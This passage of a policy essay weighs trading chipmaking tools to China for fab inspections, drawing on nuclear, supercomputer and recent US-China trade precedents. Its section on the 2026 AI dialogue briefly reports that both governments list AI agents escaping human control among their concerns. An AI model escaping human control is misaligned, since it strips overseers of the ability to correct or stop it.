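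In June 1991 the United States and Japan made supercomputer sales harder by publishing stricter rules for buyers that worried them, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists constant monitoring by security staff, audits of what the computer had done, and limits on its users and programs. Cray had already built a second machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to safeguard it, and India withdrew in December 1992. The $10 million computer stayed on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray used it to test spare parts.

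India had spent about the same sum on its own computer, the PARAM, which linked up to 256 ordinary processors to work on a problem together. Auerbach reported that by 1993 the latest version was, on paper, 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and that a basic model cost $350,000. The processors were British transputers, designed to be easy to combine. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) explain in *High-Performance Computing* that export controls could do little about such parts because factories produced leading microprocessors in batches of 100,000 or more, and dozens would fit in a suitcase. They thought the software for a large machine was much harder to create than the hardware.

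The PARAM's record supports this. *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 Down To Earth article by Martin and Raghuram, describes an attempt to move a weather forecasting program from the Cray to Indian machines. An engineer who had worked on it said that the PARAM gave inexact results and ran unstably, though he had since joined Cray's parent company and the PARAM's developers disputed his account. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had also built its own parallel computers, wanted to buy a Cray too, because it would have had to modify its own machines for the work it planned.

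Both sides of the argument about export controls could cite the case as support. Cray's trade director complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, said the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. Milhollin seems to have been closer to the truth about sales. In 1998 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries of most concern. The policy did badly as a way of getting inspections. The United States got close supervision of one machine, lost the chance to supervise a second, and had no say over the PARAMs.

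Supercomputer-level performance then became ordinary. In 1992 American rules treated a computer as a supercomputer if it could do 195 million theoretical operations a second. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 a new desktop could do 6,000 to 12,000 million, or 31 to 62 times as many. No safeguards agreement could have kept that performance scarce. They also report that Russia evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States asked for them back, but after two years of talks Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial centre in the same town.

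The PARAM supercomputer resembles the chips that Huawei makes with immersion machines, because in both cases a buyer without the best product combines many weaker ones. It is a poor guide to lithography itself. Nobody can build an EUV scanner by combining a hundred ordinary ones, and the specialised Japanese parts in China's new immersion machines are not interchangeable units that can be carried in a suitcase. Chipmaking tools have so far stayed scarce much longer than supercomputers did.

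### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the strongest technological monopoly in this comparison. It alone had atomic bombs, and with Britain it had been buying up the world's uranium. That March, a government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal made an early version of the closing-window argument. The committee argued that the monopoly could not last, so the United States should use its lead to set up a system of international control that would be safe once others had the knowledge.

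Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his representative, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity from the uranium mine onwards, and would inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

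Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. It also refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949.

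The American atomic monopoly failed to win Soviet consent to inspections, which gives critics of a trade a very clear example. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory at once in return for a promise that the United States would disarm later, an extreme form of Pauly's assurance problem. Stalin also wanted a bomb of his own, and because he had spies inside the American project, he knew the monopoly would end sooner than Groves believed.

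But the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union little. It promised eventual access to peaceful atomic energy, which did not yet exist in 1946, and would have put Soviet uranium mines and reactors under international control. The allies could offer China working chipmaking tools within a year or two and ask only to inspect fabs that would stay under Chinese control. The plan's failure shows that an adversary may refuse even when time seems to favor the monopolist, but how a better offer would have fared is guesswork.

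### INF and START

Four decades later the Soviet Union did admit American inspectors, to missile bases and a missile factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors checked them on the ground in July and August 1988, establishing a baseline within three months of the treaty taking effect.

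Monitors also lived for up to 13 years outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah. The Soviets still made a permitted long-range missile at Votkinsk, and its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Satellites could not tell the two missiles apart inside closed canisters, so the monitors examined what left the gate. Inspectors under a chip agreement could similarly check wafers or finished chips as they leave a fab, which would put the fab's secrets at less risk than inspecting the production line.

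Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a supply monopoly to trade. Each gave up missiles that frightened the other and got to send inspectors in return. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted to spend less on the arms race and improve relations with the West, so the inspections were part of a broader political change. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. But that right would be reciprocal, and when Moscow began to accept such ideas in 1987, officials in Washington worried about Soviet inspectors in American defence plants and scaled the demand back. Chip companies would probably react the same way.

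START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, went further and provided for a dozen kinds of on-site inspection. These continued from its entry into force in 1994 until it expired in 2009, through a severe Russian economic crisis. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year from 2011. The pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia then declined to resume them, and in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty. New START expired in February 2026. The United States had left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

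Barnett is right to cite START as a precedent, but the treaty also shows that inspections can end without any supplier losing its monopoly. The START inspections continued because each side wanted to see what the other had, and when relations got bad enough, that was no longer a sufficient reason for Moscow.

Parity between the two sides helped make the INF and START inspections possible, and the chip industry lacks it. Washington and Moscow had arsenals of roughly the same size and kind, so equal inspections revealed similar things to each side. Equal fab inspections today would reveal more to China than to its rivals. If Chinese toolmakers caught up, the two sides would be closer to parity, and an agreement based on mutual inspection could become easier to reach. But the allies could no longer secure one by controlling the supply of tools.

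### Iran's 2015 agreement

Iran admitted more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. No supply monopoly over nuclear equipment was involved, since Iran had already built its own centrifuges. The United States controlled access to dollar payments, and it could cut Iran off from customers in other countries by threatening foreign banks and oil buyers. Iran's oil exports roughly halved in 2012, after Europe joined the sanctions.

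The bargain began with a limited interim deal in November 2013. Iran froze parts of its programme and accepted daily inspections at its main enrichment plants. In return, it received about $7 billion in sanctions relief, including some of its own frozen money, released in monthly instalments. Iran and six powers, including China and Russia, reached the full agreement in July 2015.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The IAEA could monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium mills for 25, so that Iran could not easily supply a secret plant. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, a fixed procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. The other parties lifted their main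 nuclear sanctions in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps.

The rules on workshops and mills are at least as relevant to a chip agreement as the inspections of enrichment plants. Inspectors followed the supply chain inside Iran, for which no foreign company had sales records. Negotiators could ask for the same access to Aishengna's assembly hall and suppliers. Inspectors would then see Chinese-built scanners before they reached a fab, and the baseline would stay accurate even after foreign sales records stopped covering new machines.

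President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran let the inspectors stay and kept to the limits for another year, while European governments looked for ways to preserve some of its trade. It then began to exceed the limits in announced steps. In February 2021 it ended the inspections that the agreement had added, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. It removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022.

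Inspections in Iran continued at nearly full strength for two years and nine months after Iran lost the main benefit it had received in return. That is longer than we would expect if Iran had accepted inspections only in exchange for that benefit, though part of the reason was that Iran hoped a new American president would return to the deal. Iran then withdrew its consent gradually, which is broadly consistent with the acceptance model.

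The agreement collapsed in 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June, and American bombers joined the attack. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the agreement to bring back UN sanctions in September. In October, when the UN resolution behind the deal was due to expire, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by its restrictions. Inspectors had not been able to check some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent since before the bombing, which left uncertainty about the stockpile.

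Proponents of trading tools for inspections can say that economic pressure secured deep inspection here, from a government that deeply distrusted the United States. Critics respond that the United States later withdrew. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book wrote that the episode showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon the commitments of a predecessor from the other party. Miller (2019) advised making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and putting nuclear matters ahead of other disputes with that state. He also suggested export credits and guarantees to encourage trade, since companies may stay away from a market even after sanctions end.

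That last problem would be smaller with lithography machines. Even after lifting sanctions on Iran, Washington could not make cautious European banks lend there, but ASML would presumably want to sell an EUV machine if the Dutch government licensed it. The larger problem would remain, because a later US president could still press the Dutch to stop servicing the machine.

### How much weight a handful of cases can bear

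None of these cases closely matches the proposed bargain. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was the one attempt to use a technological monopoly to open up a great-power rival to inspection, and it failed. That single failure is very weak evidence about the odds, since even an offer with a 50% chance of success would fail half the time. Neither India nor Iran was a rival of the United States on anything like China's scale.

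The choice of cases also biases the comparison against conditional supply. Dozens of countries bought American reactors and fuel and accepted inspectors without a diplomatic crisis, so histories of the subject focus on India instead. Miller's point about sanctions applies here too, because the disputes people remember are the ones where supply pressure was working poorly. Counting all nuclear sales would make conditional supply look much more successful, but most of the buyers were allies and smaller states, which had other reasons to please Washington.

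Single cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims than for proving them. India opened more of its reactors to inspection in 2008 to get uranium that suppliers had withheld for years, and Iran admitted inspectors to get its oil customers back. Both cases contradict some critics' claim that the power to deny cannot be used to gain consent. Inspections at Tarapur outlasted the supplier's monopoly, so they do not have to end when a monopoly does. Proponents, for their part, cannot claim that denial always secures full inspections, since India went without American fuel and left a finished reactor idle rather than open all its nuclear facilities.

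In both successful trades, the country that accepted inspections got regular deliveries or income and kept part of what the other side had first asked it to give up. India kept eight reactors closed to inspectors, and Iran kept enriching uranium. A similar offer to China would ask for less than inspectors in every advanced fab, in return for a benefit that the allies had to renew.

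## What recent US-China bargaining over chips and materials shows

No government has offered China chipmaking tools in exchange for inspections. But since 2022 the United States has relaxed at least four narrower restrictions on trade with China, and each time it asked for something in return.

| What the United States relaxed | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Listing of companies it had been unable to check, from 2022 | Visits to see exported goods |
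| Restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, summer 2025 | 15 percent of the revenue from the sales |
| Controls on affiliates of listed companies, autumn 2025 | A pause in China's new rare-earth controls |
| Controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, by April 2026 | A 25 percent tariff |

Only the first of these exchanges brought American officials into Chinese premises.

### Visits to check where American goods went

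The US Commerce Department sends officials abroad to find out whether exported goods reached the buyer named on the paperwork and how the buyer is using them. Some of these end-use checks take place before Commerce grants a licence, and others after delivery. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the department's export-control agency, gives the usual reasons checks fail. Officials may not find the company at its address, the company may be unable to produce the goods or the records for them, or the host government may never schedule the visit.

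The bureau can put a company it cannot verify on its Unverified List. American firms may still sell to that company, but they can no longer use the exemptions that let them ship some controlled goods without a licence. Before shipping goods that need no licence, they must get a written statement from the buyer. The Entity List is stricter, because suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company any goods its entry covers, and the default is often to refuse one.

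Before October 2022, American requests to visit Chinese companies for checks met long delays. On 7 October, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on chips and chipmaking tools and set two deadlines for these checks. If a foreign government's inaction blocked a check for 60 days, the bureau could put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, American officials would begin moving the company to the Entity List. According to *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the second period started at once for companies already on the Unverified List, so it ran out on 6 December. On 7 October the bureau also added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC and a subsidiary of the toolmaker Naura.

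China began to schedule checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) announced on 15 December that 25 Chinese parties were coming off its lists after checks made "in cooperation with the PRC government". The bureau's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) later gave the number as 26 and claimed that the policy had "led directly to the scheduling" of checks. The bureau was praising its own work, but the timing supports the claim. Nine Russian companies faced the same policy, but their government kept blocking the checks, and the bureau put all nine on the Entity List. Russia was at war and already under heavy American controls, so its companies probably had less to lose by refusing.

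The US removed Chinese parties from the Unverified List in at least four batches: nine on the day of the new policy, 26 in December 2022, 27 in August 2023 and four in December 2023. The first nine had passed their checks before the deadlines existed, so the threat can explain at most 57 of these 66 removals. The notices count cleared companies rather than visits, so they leave out any visit that went badly.

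The policy followed much of Pauly's advice, though he was writing about larger threats. It contained a single demand, and a company that met it could come off the list while other disputes continued. A single deputy assistant secretary could approve the removal. Getting off the Entity List is much harder, because a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A government that wanted to protect its companies therefore had good reason to act before the second deadline.

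But cooperation did not protect companies from other American measures. In December 2022, the United States moved YMTC and SMEE, the Shanghai lithography company, from the Unverified List to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to blocked checks. Both were among the most important companies in China's chip industry, and passing a check would probably not have kept them off the Entity List. A Chinese official considering inspections at a leading fab would learn more from their case than from the removal of a laser company.

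China also gave up little by agreeing to end-use checks. In such a check, an official asks to see particular goods subject to American export controls and their records, then leaves. Inspectors under a chip agreement would have to count every machine in a fab, including Chinese-made ones, and keep coming back. The companies the notices name as cleared include a laser maker, a state-owned heavy machinery firm and a biologics company, but no leading-edge fab. In the acceptance model, C (the cost of being inspected) was low enough for China to agree without gaining the right to inspect American companies.

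Beijing could present all this as ordinary cooperation. The August 2023 removals came days before the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was expected in China, according to The Star's *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023). The Chinese foreign ministry said the removals showed that the two countries could settle "specific concerns through communication based on mutual respect", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

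The cooperation lasted at least fourteen months. When the bureau cleared four more companies in December 2023, it said that China was being more helpful with checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023). One of the four, Ningbo III Lasers, had been among the 31 listed in October 2022. Days later the bureau listed 13 other Chinese companies that it had been unable to verify, as Thompson Hine's *BIS adds 13 Chinese entities to Unverified List* (2023) records. A listing doesn't always mean that Beijing blocked a visit, so the 13 additions don't prove that cooperation had failed. The United States had tightened its controls on chipmaking tools again in October 2023, and Beijing evidently did not stop the visits in response.

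Proponents of trading tools for inspections can cite this as a case where China agreed to checks under pressure and did not withdraw its consent as the dispute over chips worsened. But the checks only required China to show a few imported goods, which is far less intrusive than opening its most advanced fabs.

### Chips that China could buy and mostly didn't

Beijing reacted very differently to the prospect of built-in chip monitoring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' location or be disabled remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. Washington had reversed its restriction on H20 sales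 to China only weeks earlier.

The regulator had some reason to suspect American intentions. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require that, within 180 days, exported AI chips have a way to verify their location. The draft also ordered a study of further mechanisms, such as limiting a chip's performance, but did not require a remote off switch. Location checks would be cheap. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 servers, which chips would contact to show where they were, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

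Such devices are hard to agree on because buyers have to trust that a foreign chip does only what its maker claims, not because of cost. CSIS compares the dispute to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device with keys available to the government, which gave European and Asian firms a chance to market alternatives. A visiting inspector is easier to control than a foreign chip, because the host can provide an escort and decide which rooms to open. Beijing might therefore accept inspectors in a fab more readily than American monitoring devices on chips, even though the inspectors would see more. The summons may also have been a way to steer Chinese buyers towards Huawei, in which case it is weak evidence of Beijing's attitude to verification.

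Washington mainly asked for money in return for allowing chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell more chips there if it paid 15 percent of the revenue to the US Treasury. Matthew Pottinger, his chief China adviser in his first term, complained that this risked giving up a strategic advantage "for $20 billion and Nvidia's bottom line", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025). Chatham House reports that the administration also relaxed controls on the more powerful H200 and imposed a 25 percent tariff. It issued licences case by case to approved Chinese customers. These deals at least show that Washington will relax controls for money, which Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead would not have allowed. Washington has not yet asked for access to Chinese fabs in return.

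China bought few H200s. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" and attributed it to their efforts to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending an administration criticized for selling chips to China, so low sales were convenient for him. But his account is consistent with Trivium China's report after the May summit that Beijing was restricting imports of American chips.

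#### Whether tools are the stronger offer

Chinese fabs kept buying foreign chipmaking tools while Chinese customers passed up the H200, probably because of Beijing's industrial policy. A government that wants its own chip industry has reason to discourage purchases of the H200, which competes with Huawei's chips, and to permit purchases of ASML scanners, which help make them. On this evidence, tools look like a better offer than chips.

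However, the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese companies have found other ways to use better ones. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If that is roughly right, well over a third would have come from outside licensed chip imports. Chinese companies evidently want foreign computing power, even if Beijing does not want them to depend on American deliveries.

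Tool purchases also don't show what China would give up besides money. ASML sells its immersion machines without requiring inspections, and even so Beijing has told fabs to buy half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. Offering EUV machines in return for inspections would be a much better test, because China can't currently buy those machines on any terms.

The United States might also offer China access to rented computing power. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced a rule that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres abroad. If it works, the United States could offer to restore some of that access in return for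 inspections.

President Trump may also have weakened any future offer of chips. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in the same week that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would roughly restore the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. If Beijing expects to get the chips by waiting, it has little reason to open its fabs to inspectors in exchange for them now.

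### China's power to withhold minerals

China also has chokepoints. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in chips and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology and equipment. In April 2025 China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for products from smartphones to missiles. That October it widened the rare-earth controls and began controlling certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

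China's October controls quickly brought a concession from the United States, which at the end of September had extended its technology controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. A month after that extension, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, a Greek report that draws on the Financial Times, describes the exchange as part of a broader deal on tariffs and port fees.

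China used its hold on scarce goods to get the United States to relax a technology control. Critics who doubt that withholding goods can ever win a concession need to account for this. But the United States gave up only a month-old rule, and it didn't have to let anyone into a factory. Each side had also promised to suspend a published regulation, so the other could see at once whether it had done so.

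The wider understanding was harder to keep. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes it as an American promise to hold off on new technology curbs in exchange for a steady flow of Chinese minerals. By November 2026 American officials were complaining that rare earths were arriving in smaller volumes or more slowly than they expected. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new rule on overseas data centres violated the leaders' understandings. A deal on fab inspections would have to define compliance much more precisely, because inspectors' access is harder to measure than mineral shipments.

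#### Two expiry dates

Reports give different dates for the end of the truce because China extended two sets of pauses separately. The pause in the October 2025 rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, along with the wider trade truce. The pause in the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ends on 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need Chinese licences, and a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

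Beijing extended the second pause on 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures over the chip rule. It could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the pause lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, told the press that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but added, "We do have many options." The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

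Both governments are thus extending the bargain for short periods at a time, much as the allies might if they supplied parts and servicing in stages.

#### What mineral leverage does to a tools deal

One of Dylan's conditions for using a chokepoint is that the other side can't retaliate more than the seller can bear. It is doubtful that the allies meet this condition, because China can restrict mineral exports. If the allies cut off servicing for immersion machines, as the MATCH Act's supporters want, Beijing could respond by letting its mineral controls come back into force, and some of the harm would fall on allied factories.

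Yet China's power to withhold minerals could also make a trade easier to agree on, because Beijing could use it if the allies missed a delivery of chipmaking parts. In the acceptance model, this threat raises q, the probability that the allies keep their promise.

That protection may not last, because American officials are urging other economic powers to diversify away from Chinese minerals. If they succeed, China's bargaining power would shrink while its own toolmakers reduced the value of the allied offer. A deal that relied on each side's ability to punish the other would be easiest to sustain before either found substitutes. This gives the closing-window argument a second deadline, which its proponents have not emphasized.

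### The AI dialogue and the December meeting

The two governments also held their first dialogue on AI itself during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking, biological weapons and AI agents that escape human control among the risks that concern both countries.

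Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November public statements had still not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Both are small steps of the sort Barnett thinks could build trust, and neither requires a government to open a fab to inspectors.

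Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks has an advantage for anyone who wants to trade tools for inspections, because Bessent is involved in both the AI talks and the chip controls. He leads on relations with China and set up the dialogue with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the November chip rule. The drawback is that a quarrel over tariffs or soybeans could stall the AI talks, and Pauly's research suggests keeping such disputes separate.

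Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. According to the Chinese state news agency, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control. China's published summary of the meeting did not mention AI chips. Neither government seems to have publicised a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, if one took place.

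Presidents Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the bilateral talks. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as the topics and tariffs as a possible result. Neither report mentions chipmaking tools or inspections.

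Their absence is weak evidence, because the two governments had not published a detailed agenda before Shenzhen either, as Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War* noted at the time. Negotiators would also have good reason to keep such an offer secret. But the absence is consistent with the earlier summits. Greer said that chip export controls had not come up in May, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

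Domestic politics gives the two presidents different reasons to hurry. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington before it. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January. In NDTV's syndicated report *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling a push for stricter controls on high-end AI chips. Within weeks, the new Congress could try to block any promise of chipmaking tools that Trump made in Miami.
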